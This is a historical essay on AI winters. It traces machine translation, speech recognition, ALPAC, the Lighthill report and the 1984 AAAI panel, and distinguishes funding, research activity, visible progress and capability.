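# Could AI winters recur, and what does a fall in visible AI progress mean?

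## What an AI winter is, and why visible progress can fall

An AI winter is a lasting fall in interest and funding across the field of artificial intelligence (AI). AI is the branch of computing that tries to get machines to do what people can do and computers so far cannot. Since the 1950s, it has gone through several rounds of high hopes, disappointment and lost money. In *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, a history of AI in the United States, Garvey (2018) notes that commentators often described the years between booms as a "Winter" of decline, pessimism and low funding. He also warns that AI insiders and developers wrote most histories of the field, usually from an American point of view.

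This definition is stricter than everyday use. It excludes a bad season for technology shares and the collapse of a single branch, such as American machine translation research, which lost its sponsors after 1966. The slump that followed the 1980s boom does qualify. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, says it lasted two decades in his Communications of the ACM column *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024). He found that by 2010 references to artificial intelligence in a large body of English text had dropped to less than a third of their peak rate. A later column in the same magazine, *Between the Booms* (2024), adds that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. But in South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s, so this "field-wide" slump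 may have covered little more than the United States and Britain.

Haigh's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) explains why AI was unusually exposed to such a slump. A handful of well-connected laboratories did most of the early work, and they needed large, expensive computers. For decades they produced little that a company could sell and that might have attracted other sponsors. In the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, most of it at MIT and Stanford, and asked for no specific deliverables. A field that depends on a few rich sponsors has to keep persuading them that a spectacular success is close.

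### The 1984 panel

The name "AI winter" comes from the boom of the early 1980s. Companies were buying expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and DARPA had just begun the Strategic Computing Initiative, a large research programme. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas, a session discussed the worry that expectations had risen too high. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) contains the discussion.

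Drew McDermott of Yale, who chaired it, opened with a worst case set five years ahead. The Strategic Computing Initiative collapses because its autonomous vehicles do not work. The Japanese government abandons its Fifth Generation project, every start-up fails and the large companies lose interest. Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people called this condition the "AI Winter", so the term was already in use. It plays on nuclear winter, the global cooling that scientists feared soot from a nuclear war would cause. McDermott thought both his worst case and a milder version of it were unlikely.

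Accounts of the session differ, and some make claims that the printed record does not support. A 2014 copy of the encyclopedia article *AI winter* attributes the warning to Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, two leading AI researchers. It also defines a winter as a chain reaction in which pessimism among researchers leads to pessimism in the press, then a severe cut in funding, then the end of serious research. Other retellings attribute this chain to the panellists. But Minsky was not on the panel. His name comes up once, when the science journalist Mitchell Waldrop lists him among the experts at a seminar in New York State earlier that week. The other speakers were Schank, from Yale; Ron Ohlander of DARPA; B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University; and John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University. None of them set out the four steps, and Schank rejected one of the steps, calling the press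 "completely and utterly irrelevant".

Schank was frightened by big business. Schlumberger, Xerox, Texas Instruments and others were opening AI groups, and many of the people in them knew little about the subject. He expected these groups to deliver less than their employers hoped. The companies' presidents would then complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, far above the agency that paid for the research. On his account, funding can collapse even if the technology is sound and the staff are good, because the work might take more years than anyone had planned for.

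John McDermott doubted that disappointment leads to a collapse in funding. He expected customers to come away better informed and carry on even if a system did less than they hoped, staff needed more than a day's training, some projects failed, or the finished program made mistakes. Someone in the audience objected that companies which trained their people from a book and a tutorial did have high expectations, and that much of the big money was going to those companies. Ohlander foresaw a shake-out among the companies but steady or rising government support. Asked about DARPA's retreat from speech research in the 1970s, he said there was no chance of a repeat. Chandrasekaran predicted an "AI dusk", with a smaller and less fragile bubble. Drew McDermott's worst case was closest to what happened, as DARPA gave up its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987 and the expert-systems industry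 collapsed soon afterwards.

Schank also feared a shortage of researchers, which could happen even in the middle of a boom. An ARPA official had told him that the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on. Companies were paying scientists to become developers, and Schank thought that running a university laboratory had become the least appealing job on the market. If people stopped doing the science, he said, AI would be in its "dark ages".

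### Four quantities that can move apart

Money and research are therefore separate, although the word "winter" covers both, and visible progress and capability must also be distinguished. *Money* is what governments, companies and investors spend on AI. *Research activity* is the work itself and the number of people who do it. *Visible progress* is what outsiders can observe: papers, products, demonstrations, test scores and press coverage. *Capability* is what the best existing systems can do, whether or not the public has seen it. Any two of these can diverge, and each pair did so at least once in the decades before 2000.

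AI research activity did not fall with its funding in the 1970s. In 1973 the United States Congress barred ARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose, which most affected the laboratories that depended on ARPA money. Yet membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Writing in Communications of the ACM, Haigh concludes that the "first AI winter", which many accounts place between 1974 and 1980, never happened. The researchers who lost their contracts were also the people most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, which would help explain those accounts. Membership is a rough measure, since people can join a society without doing research, and Haigh presents it as a first step, but the increase is hard to reconcile with a shrinking field.

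In the same years, membership tripled and research activity grew, but capability did not keep pace. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted that in much less than 25 years machines could take over any human function in an organisation. Researchers later used the mathematics of computational complexity to analyse their favourite problems, including planning, learning and game playing. Most turned out to be NP-complete or worse, which means, roughly, that the time every known method needs to solve them in full grows extremely fast as the problem gets larger.

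Investment can also grow faster than visible progress. At the 1984 panel, when large companies were rushing into the field, an audience member asked for examples of expert systems that had succeeded in operation during the past five years. The questioner knew only of R1, John McDermott's program for configuring computers at Digital Equipment Corporation. McDermott and colleagues report that John McDermott named several systems, but could not say how regularly anyone used the ones outside Digital or how much they saved.

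Neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many connections, are an example of research that continued without visible progress. The standard AI textbooks of the early 1980s gave the impression that the idea was dead, and Elaine Rich dismissed it in two sentences in her 1983 textbook. But work continued, much of it in engineering schools and under names such as pattern recognition. Capability then grew while money for AI was scarce. Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM that in 1996 the company NCR built neural-network digit recognition, developed at Bell Labs, into its commercial cheque-reading machines, when AI conferences were still losing attendance and grants were hard to get.

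Outsiders want to know how capable AI is, but what they see is visible progress, which can overstate or understate capability. In 1971 Terry Winograd of MIT presented SHRDLU, a program that discussed a simulated table of toy blocks in fluent English and rearranged the blocks. Textbooks reprinted its conversation for decades. Winograd later said that he had scripted the dialogue carefully and that the program never worked reliably, even with blocks. The *demonstration gap* is the difference between success on chosen examples and reliable performance in ordinary use, and SHRDLU's was wide. IBM had the opposite problem. By 1984, the year of the Austin panel, its researchers had a system that could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of five thousand words, but a mainframe computer had to work overnight on each sentence, which made the system, in Haigh's words, "hard to demonstrate".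 An observer who judged by demonstrations alone would have wrongly ranked SHRDLU above IBM's system.

### Why visible progress falls

A fall in visible progress is thus a symptom, and it has several possible causes.

The simplest explanation for a fall in visible progress is a real slowdown, in which the best systems improve less than they did before. This is usually unintended and happens because existing methods stop producing gains or money runs out. In that case, even people inside the laboratories with full access to the newest systems would find little that the previous ones could not do. A developer may also choose to stop training or releasing systems for a time, which is a *deliberate pause*. Evidence of a pause would include a dated decision, staff and computers moved to other work, and renewed progress once the developer lifted it.

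With *withholding*, capability keeps rising but the public can't see it, because developers and governments keep results, methods or whole systems secret for commercial, security or safety reasons. The best evidence tends to emerge late, when documents show that a discovery was made in secret before it was made publicly. A sudden silence from specialists who still have their jobs and budgets may be an earlier sign. Withholding is not always clearly distinct from a pause. A developer that finishes a system and then holds back its release has paused in one sense, but capability has already risen.

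Sometimes results are also public, but outsiders cannot judge their value. Anyone can notice that a translated menu has become readable, but few people can tell whether a long mathematical proof is correct or new. Tests can also stop showing improvement once the best systems score near the maximum, a problem called *saturation*. With results like these, specialists would report large changes in the same months in which the general public noticed none and the older tests showed none.

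Expectations can also fall when the technology hasn't changed. A striking demonstration leads people to believe a system has general ability, then ordinary use exposes the demonstration gap and the news turns bad. If this is what happened, a second look at the original demonstration would reveal hand-picked examples or narrow conditions, and records of ordinary use would show poor results from the start.

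These causes can occur together, and one can lead to another. If sponsors withdraw after expectations are corrected, the research loses people and equipment and really does slow down, even where the methods would have worked with a few more years. Schank's story about the company presidents follows this sequence. The order of events therefore matters as much as the size of the fall, and the same three questions apply to each case below: what could the public see, what was happening in the research, and why did the two differ?

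## Machine translation and speech recognition, 1954 to 2016

Machine translation, the use of computers to translate text from one language into another, gave most people their first idea that computers could do more than arithmetic. On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards in Roman letters. An IBM 701 computer then printed English translations, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The next morning, the New York Times and other large newspapers put the story on their front pages. In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins calls this probably the most influential publicity machine translation has ever had.

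### Six rules and 250 words

IBM had built the system with Georgetown University, where Leon Dostert directed the language institute and the linguist Paul Garvin worked out the rules. The dictionary held about 250 Russian words, stems and endings, each with at most two English equivalents. Every entry also had numerical codes, each of which could trigger one of six rules. Following these rules, the computer checked the codes of a neighbouring entry and then chose the first or second equivalent, left something out, or reversed the order of two words.

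The stem *ugl-*, for example, can mean "coal" or "angle", so its code directs the computer to the next entry, which is the ending. The ending *-a* in *ugla* selects "angle", while the ending of *uglya* selects "coal". The code on *-a* then triggers another rule that puts "of" in front of the word. With these rules, the computer produced "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius", a sentence that reporters liked to quote. The ambiguity was easy to resolve because the two Russian words have different endings, so the next entry always determines the meaning.

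The program did not represent nouns, verbs or clauses. In one chemistry sentence the subject of the verb is "science", but the rule that translated the verb as "constitutes" checked the nearer word "compounds", which Garvin had coded to give the right answer. Hutchins calls this "a bit of trickery". None of the sixty or so sentences contained a negative, a question or a subordinate clause. Hutchins nevertheless rejects the suspicion of fraud. The program did run, and with more dictionary entries it could have translated other chemistry sentences of the same pattern. But the sentences that newspapers preferred, about politics, law and military affairs, depended on entries that Garvin had designed for the occasion.

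Dostert called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk" of electronic translation, after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights. He forecast that computer translation in important fields of several languages might be achieved in five years, perhaps three. According to Macdonald (1954), he thought about a hundred rules might be enough to translate any Russian sentence. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) soon began funding his institute, giving about $400,000 over three years and nearly $1.5 million afterwards. The enlarged Georgetown group studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then dropped it, so the money the demonstration attracted went into different methods.

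### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician, surveyed the prospects of machine translation for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1951. He was never enthusiastic about full automation. Time's *Translation Trouble* reported that he had given up hope of acceptable machine translation of literature and was aiming at technical prose. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) argued that no computer could match a good human translator even on ordinary text.

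*Five Generations of MT*, a later survey, reprints his example, a children's story of four sentences. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen," and the story ends with John very happy. An English reader takes "pen" to mean a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. A translator has to choose between the two meanings if the target language has separate words for them. Garvin's rules could not make that choice, because nothing in the neighbouring words or endings indicates the size of anything. Searching more of the text would not help much either, because "the pen was in the box" contains the same words but calls for the other meaning.

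The reader relies on knowledge about boxes and pens. Bar-Hillel concluded that a translating machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and he thought it chimerical to supply one. His example is decisive against rules that inspect adjacent words, but it is weaker as a proof of impossibility because it assumes that people would have to write the encyclopedia down. Later systems drew some of the same knowledge, imperfectly, from very large amounts of text. Bar-Hillel had little faith in that route and criticised the "overestimation" of statistics in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960). In the same survey, he argued that partly mechanised translation of high quality was within reach, so he was objecting to one goal and not to the whole field.

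Oettinger (1963), a prominent researcher who had worked on machine translation at Harvard, agreed with him and wrote that the idea of fully automatic high-quality translation had "blossomed like a vigorous weed" among propagandists and wishful users. In 1964 Oettinger joined the committee that would advise the government on the field.

### ALPAC

By then the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had supported the work for about a decade, and they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. In April 1964 the Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The Academy published the committee's findings as *Language and Machines* in November 1966. The committee accepted that research could merit funding either because it was intellectually important and relevant to an agency's mission,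 or because it promised early savings, better performance or a way to meet an operational need. It judged machine translation mainly on the second ground because the sponsors had funded most of the work for practical purposes.

The committee first asked whether the government needed machine translation, and found no shortage of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service, a federal office that gave translation work to specialists working at home, had 4,000 people under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The committee then compared the methods in use for Russian scientific text. The figures for machine translation come from the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio, which used a translating computer daily and employed people to correct its output.

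| Method | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | Time | Committee's rating of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force staff translators | $40 | no figure | good |
| Outside contractors | $33 | usually 65 days, plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words | fair to good |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $21.60 | 15 days for 50 pages | fair |
| Machine output corrected by people | $36 | 109 days on average | fair |
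| Raw machine output | $7.63 | no figure | unsatisfactory |

Only the raw output was cheap, and the committee worked out what happened to that saving once people had to read it. The saving per thousand words is the cost of human translation, minus the cost of machine output, minus the value of the extra reading time:

S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H)

Human translation cost $21.60 per thousand words and machine translation $7.63, so the machine saved $13.97 before anybody read the text. Readers took about twice as long over machine output, 0.16 hours per thousand words against 0.08. At $10 an hour, the extra time cost 80 cents per reader. The saving was gone by the eighteenth reader, and at least one agency routinely made 175 copies.

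To assess quality, the psychologist John Carroll, a committee member, had 36 people rate sentences from three human and three machine translations of the same Russian book. On a nine-point scale of intelligibility, the half of the raters who knew no Russian gave the human translations average scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. In a separate test, people who read uncorrected machine translations of physics texts scored 29 per cent lower on comprehension than people who read a human translation, and read 21 per cent more slowly. Correcting the machine output by hand made up part of the difference, but the 23 translators whom the committee asked to try this took about as long as they would have taken to translate from scratch.

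From these results the committee concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". It printed recent output from four systems beside sentences from the 1954 system and remarked that the older ones were easier to read. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that this compared general-purpose systems, two of them experimental, with a program built for a few chosen sentences. He also faults the committee for considering only Russian and the needs of American agencies. This second criticism is more serious, because a multilingual business or a public body with several official languages might have weighed the costs and benefits differently. But the figures on cost and comprehension do not depend on the comparison with 1954, and Hutchins grants that the quality was poor and the scepticism justified.

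The committee still recommended support for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science that should not be judged by any foreseeable use in translation. It also wanted practical work to speed up human translation, improve the measurement of quality and develop aids such as automatic glossaries. West German army translators with ordinary dictionaries had taken on average 66 per cent more time than colleagues with a computer-made glossary for their text. The glossary users had also made a third fewer errors. Before publication, some officials feared that agencies would read the findings as a reason to stop paying for computational linguistics too. Pierce therefore added a statement proposing $2.5 to $3 million a year for four or five research centres.

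The agencies acted on the negative part of the ALPAC report. According to Hutchins, substantial American funding for machine translation ended for some twenty years, and interest in the subject became "something to keep quiet about". Nelson (1967), in Science, found that only a small number of American institutions still had projects. But the decline had begun before the report. The projects at Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, Georgetown received no funding after 1963, and Harvard's project ended in 1964. Other work continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at Texas until 1975. The Air Force also kept using its machine until 1970, when it switched to one that ran Systran, a program by a former member of the Georgetown project. With ALPAC, therefore, expectations fell to match a capability that had always been low, and the loss of funding then actually slowed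 American research.

### From Pierce's letter to Harpy

In 1969, Pierce criticized research on speech recognition, the conversion of spoken words into text, in a letter to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America. "Whither Speech Recognition?" was harsher than anything in the ALPAC findings. He argued that people follow speech because they know the language and have a good idea of what the speaker is likely to mean, so a device without such understanding would stay limited to small vocabularies and careful speakers. He also wrote that most of his colleagues behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers", building and demonstrating systems without producing results that the next group could rely on. Bell Laboratories largely gave up speech recognition research until after Pierce left in 1971.

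That same year ARPA started a five-year speech programme that cost about $15 million. A study group under Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University had already specified the target. By 1976 a system should accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with a 1,000-word vocabulary, and misunderstand fewer than 10 per cent of sentences. The specification allowed "a highly artificial syntax" and a narrow task.

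Carnegie Mellon's Harpy system met the programme's target. Bruce Lowerre and Raj Reddy had compiled every sentence Harpy would accept into a single network of about 15,000 states, which it searched for the path that best matched the sound. Dennis Klatt, who reviewed the programme in 1977, reported that Harpy had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and understood 95 per cent of its test sentences. But its grammar allowed an average of only 33 words at any point in a sentence, which made the task easier than the vocabulary size suggests. A system from Bolt Beranek and Newman allowed about 196 and understood 44 per cent.

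The system met ARPA's written target, using a trick in the grammar that the specification permitted, but it was much less successful as a step towards understanding unrestricted speech. ARPA, which had by then turned to work with more immediate military uses, declined to pay for a second programme. The encyclopedia article *AI winter* gives a more dramatic account, in which the agency had expected a system that could obey a pilot, felt duped and cancelled the contract in 1974. However, the programme's final tests took place in 1976. ARPA and the researchers do seem to have had different systems in mind, despite the numerical target.

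### Choosing the most probable sentence

The method that eventually worked came largely from IBM, where Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist, led a speech group from 1972. James and Janet Baker, who had developed a related approach at Carnegie Mellon, joined him. The group treated recognition as guessing which words had most probably produced a given sound, rather than trying to write down how people understand speech.

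Let A be the recorded sound and W a possible sequence of words. The system should choose the W with the highest probability given A. By Bayes' rule, P(W | A) = P(A | W) × P(W) / P(A). The sound is the same for every candidate, so P(A) makes no difference to the ranking, and the task becomes to maximise

P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor, the *acoustic model*, gives the probability that someone saying these words will produce this sound. Engineers estimate it from transcribed recordings. The second, the *language model*, gives the probability that someone would say these words. IBM estimated it by counting how often each word followed the two before it in a large body of text.

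Suppose someone says "send the mail today" on a bad phone line, and the sound fits "nail" slightly better than "mail". With invented numbers, the acoustic model gives "send the nail today" 0.006 and "send the mail today" 0.004. The language model gives the "nail" sentence 0.0000002 and the "mail" sentence 0.00003, because people send mail far more often than nails in the text used for counting. The system multiplies the two numbers for each sentence and gets 0.0000000012 for "nail" and 0.00000012 for "mail". It prints "mail", which is a hundred times as probable even though it fitted the sound less well.

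Word counts partly answered Pierce, who had said that a recogniser needs a sense of what the speaker is likely to say. They supplied a crude one without any understanding. They needed heavy computation, but they improved with more text and faster computers, whereas Harpy's designers had to write a grammar by hand for each new task.

### Shared tests

DARPA, as ARPA was now called, returned to speech recognition in the mid-1980s as part of its Strategic Computing Initiative. Mark Liberman, a linguist who took part, described in a 2010 obituary of Jelinek how the agency's programme manager, Charles Wayne, protected the new programme from the kind of criticism Pierce had made. All groups received the same training recordings, then ran their systems on recordings they had not seen. The National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory with no system of its own, scored the output.

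Speech recognition systems are usually scored by *word error rate*, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words the speaker said. If a system turns "send the mail today" into "send a nail today", it has made two errors in four words, a rate of 50 per cent. Because research groups were judged on this score and not on hand-picked examples, a group could show that a change had cut errors by a twentieth, which no demonstration would reveal, and other groups could copy the change within a year.

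The score still depends heavily on the task. Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx, which Kai-Fu Lee built in the late 1980s, recognised speakers it had never heard before in a vocabulary of 997 words. Its error rate was 4 per cent with the tightest grammar and 29 per cent with no grammar at all. When a test became easy, DARPA moved on to a harder one, from read questions about ships to newspaper text, news broadcasts and telephone conversations between strangers. The best published error rate thus jumped upwards every few years while the technology improved, and only results on the same kind of speech can show a trend. For Switchboard, a collection of American telephone conversations, it looks like this:

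| Year | System | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | IBM | 43% |
| 2004 | IBM | 15.2% |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.9% |

Most of the fall in errors up to 2004 came from better statistics and more data. Progress on this kind of speech then slowed for several years, until researchers replaced a central part of the acoustic model with many-layered neural networks. Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft reported in 2011 that this change cut errors on Switchboard from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent, in a simpler set-up than IBM's of 2004. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Wayne Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.9 per cent for both professional transcribers and their system. IBM soon afterwards measured a rate of 5.1 per cent for careful transcribers. On a second set of recordings, of calls between friends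 and relatives, both people and machines made roughly twice as many errors. The claim of parity holds for one sort of telephone conversation, and is little evidence of how well the system handles background noise or unfamiliar accents.

### Translation returns

Jelinek's colleagues at IBM applied the same formula to translation. To translate French into English, their system searched for the English sentence that maximised the probability of the French given the English, multiplied by the probability of the English. Peter Brown and colleagues described the method in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990). They trained the system on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages, without writing any rules of French grammar. In a 1993 DARPA test, judges found the system's English more fluent than Systran's but less faithful to the French. The result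 was modest, though Systran had the advantage of decades of hand-written rules.

The public saw little of this work for more than ten years. Free translation on the web began in 1997 with AltaVista's Babel Fish, which used Systran's rule-based system, as Google did at first. Google introduced its own statistical system in 2006, starting with Arabic, and had replaced Systran by late 2007. In the autumn of 2016 it began to switch to neural networks, which read a whole sentence before translating it. Yonghui Wu and colleagues at Google reported that, on isolated simple sentences, human judges found an average of 60 per cent fewer errors than in the previous system's translations. The change looked sudden to users, although researchers had been publishing neural translation systems since 2014 and the statistical work behind Google's earlier service was by then a quarter of a century old.

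### Progress under other names

Histories of AI often say that researchers in these years avoided the name "artificial intelligence", and that the field therefore got no credit for its achievements. There is evidence for the first claim. John Markoff wrote in the New York Times in 2005 that at AI's low point some computer scientists avoided the term for fear of looking like "wild-eyed dreamers". The term "machine translation" carried a similar stigma twenty years before that low point. After ALPAC, Pierce requested money for "computational linguistics" and warned that the sum did not cover immediate practical applications.

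For speech the claim is much weaker. Harpy came out of an AI laboratory, and nobody hid that. Jelinek's group had not labeled its work AI in the first place. Its members came mostly from information theory, physics and mathematics, and they published in engineering journals. They thought the AI methods of the time, which relied on hand-written rules about language, were a mistake. Calling their results AI in 1985 would have credited AI researchers with their rivals' work.

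The progress itself was visible. Researchers published their error rates, and Dragon Systems, the Bakers' company, began selling a dictation program for continuous speech in 1997. But a newspaper reader could not easily see that this work was part of the same history as the failed promises of the 1950s and 1970s. Someone who judged AI by what went under that name would have underestimated the research, unlike someone who followed speech recognition. By 2016 the label had become an advantage again. The Microsoft team that announced human parity in October belonged to a division formed weeks earlier and named Artificial Intelligence and Research.

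## The Lighthill report and the research cuts of the 1970s

In 1971 the Science Research Council (SRC), Britain's main funder of university science, asked Sir James Lighthill for an outsider's view of artificial intelligence. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician known for his work in fluid dynamics, and he had never worked in AI. The council had to decide whether to buy expensive American computers for Edinburgh and Sussex, the two main British centres. It already worried that the research was not delivering what its promoters had promised, as Bushell recounts in *Brain boxes* (2025). The council published Lighthill's survey in 1973 together with four replies. Many histories treat the survey as the start of the supposed first AI winter.

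### Lighthill's three categories

In *Artificial Intelligence* (1972), Lighthill sorted research into three categories by purpose. Category A was advanced automation, which aimed to replace people at particular tasks such as reading printed characters, assembling products or proving theorems. Category C was the computer-based study of the central nervous system, in which researchers built models and compared them with the findings of psychologists and neurobiologists. Category B, for both "bridge" and "building robots", lay between them. Lighthill used "robot" loosely, for any device or program that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job. These included chess programs and SHRDLU, Winograd's program for talking about toy blocks.

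Lighthill found respectable if disappointing results in automation and in the study of the nervous system. He thought robot building deserved funding only if it contributed ideas to the other two areas, and that it had mostly failed to do so. This made him doubt that AI was a single field. He expected it to split within 25 years, with the useful parts joining engineering, psychology and neurobiology.

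In Lighthill's examples, programs worked when their developers had put in a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject. His model of success was Dendral, which inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. Programs meant to solve problems of any kind had always disappointed, and he blamed the combinatorial explosion.

### The combinatorial explosion

Suppose a program must choose among ten possible actions at every step. Five steps give 10⁵ = 100,000 possible sequences, which a computer that checks a million sequences a second can search in a tenth of a second. Twenty steps give 10²⁰ sequences, which would take the same computer about three million years. In general, b choices over n steps give bⁿ sequences. Faster hardware helps very little, because a machine a thousand times as fast can search only three steps further in the same time.

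Researchers dealt with this by using *heuristics*, rules of thumb that direct a search towards promising choices and ignore the rest. The savings can be enormous:

| Choices left at each step | Sequences of 5 steps | Sequences of 20 steps | Time to check all 20-step sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 10²⁰ | about 3 million years |
| 3 | 243 | about 3.5 billion | about 58 minutes |
| 2 | 32 | about 1 million | about 1 second |

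But a rule this severe may discard the right answer. If only one sequence solves the problem, and the rule keeps the correct choice 95 per cent of the time at each step, it keeps the solution through all twenty steps only 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). A good heuristic therefore requires knowledge of the subject. Lighthill complained that people supplied this knowledge. The best chess programs played like experienced club amateurs, and he credited most of their skill to the humans who had written the formula for judging a position. SHRDLU, running on a large computer, could only just hold a slow conversation about a table of blocks, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent the method from being extended to a much wider world.

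Lighthill's forecasts have a mixed record. He reported a general view that systems able to learn and organise a large body of knowledge for themselves were not a realistic prospect for the twentieth century, and that view proved correct. But he also wrote that machine recognition of handwriting "appears completely out of reach". The cheque-reading machines of 1996 did it by learning from examples, an approach he had largely dismissed.

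### The replies

The longest reply in the published volume, *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), came from Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex. He proposed that B should stand for "basic" research, meaning the study of any mechanism that can produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not it is useful and whether or not brains work that way. He wrote that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and were already trying to find good heuristics, though nobody could yet tell how much heuristics could achieve.

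John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of AI, argued along the same lines in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. Lighthill had praised an automatic landing system for aircraft as proof that ordinary engineering could beat AI. McCarthy pointed out that the system relied on radio signals and a clear, straight runway. Landing on an unprepared dirt strip that a machine had to find by sight, and that might have cows on it, was a different problem. He also thought Lighthill had misread chess programs, whose mistakes came mostly from failing to examine a line of play rather than from misjudging the final position. But McCarthy conceded that much AI work suffered from what he called the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone makes a computer do something new and publishes the fact without explaining how the program works.

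Lighthill and his critics therefore agreed on the arithmetic. They disagreed about whether there were general principles for finding and using knowledge that researchers could discover by studying toy problems. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, doubted that there was much to find. He sided with Lighthill but thought it would be disastrous to conclude that AI should get either no support or privileged access to money. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh also sided with Lighthill, and used his reply to introduce the term "cognitive science". But he expressed sympathy for Sutherland's idea of basic research, so he supported Lighthill less fully than Bushell suggests.

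Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, wrote the fourth reply. He complained that Lighthill had read the leading Americans but had not asked for their opinions. He wrote that a laboratory robot was test equipment, like a wind tunnel, and that nobody would define aerodynamics as building wind tunnels. He asked for an American DEC-10 computer so that British researchers could run American programs. Sutherland wanted one too, but he had weakened the case for more money by writing that much British work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories and that spending £1 million at once would not be worthwhile.

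In June 1973 the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in London, in which Lighthill faced Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory. AIAI's *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution* (2017) preserves the recording. The programme listing, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, gives Lighthill's thesis. McCarthy's notes, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), open with his view that AI studies intellectual mechanisms independently of their applications and of how brains carry them out. He later recalled telling Lighthill that physicists had studied turbulence for a century without fully understanding it, and Lighthill, an expert on fluids, replying that it was time to give up on turbulence too. McCarthy regretted that the BBC cut this exchange from the programme.

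Michie's group had new evidence in 1973. Its robot, Freddy, could use a camera to pick the parts of a toy car out of a heap and then assemble them by touch. This was impressive for the time, but each new assembly task took a day or two of programming, which fits Lighthill's pattern rather well.

### Why the council asked, and what it cut

*What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) uses Lighthill's papers to show that the SRC gave him a "preliminary steer" before he began his survey, which historians had long read as an independent verdict. Agar also traces the survey's central judgement to a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. A mathematician with that belief was likely to mark down work that was neither useful engineering nor biology. Ironically, Michie had already divided the field into much the same three categories in his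 own survey of the subject for 1964, with a question mark on the bridge category.

Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, goes further than Agar and says the SRC commissioned the survey specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. The laboratory certainly had enemies and internal quarrels. Gregory had left in 1970, and the remaining groups were fighting over administrative work and access to computers. In a 1982 letter quoted by Agar, Lighthill claimed that his findings had allowed Edinburgh to continue its main AI work "very satisfactorily while Michie moved to the sidelines". The letter is better evidence of what Lighthill thought he had achieved than of what the council had intended eleven years earlier. In either case, the survey was partly a means of settling a local dispute. The combinatorial explosion was still a real problem, but the timing of the cuts is weak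 evidence of any change in what the technology could do.

The size of the cuts is uncertain. Lighthill made no costed recommendations, and the published version of his report left out his comments on particular British projects. Bushell writes that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly, and a widely used textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig says that the government ended support at all but two universities. But the SRC still funded some AI research in the later 1970s, including Popeye, a Sussex program that interpreted confusing pictures of overlapping letters, and Mecho, an Edinburgh program that solved mechanics problems written in English. Edinburgh also got its DEC-10, on which David Warren and colleagues had by 1977 built a fast version of Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Britain lacked a large new programme, however. An introduction to the republished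 work by Lighthill and colleagues says the loss of confidence lasted almost a decade, until a review in September 1982 led to new money under the government's Alvey Programme.

### The Mansfield Amendment

In the United States the pressure came from Congress. Critics of the Vietnam War thought the armed forces had too much influence over universities, and Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, sponsored a clause in the defence authorisation act of November 1969. It prohibited the Department of Defense from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". This 1969 clause is the one known as the Mansfield Amendment, although Communications of the ACM dates the restriction on ARPA to 1973. Congress softened the clause within a year to require only a "potential relationship", as judged by the Secretary of Defense.

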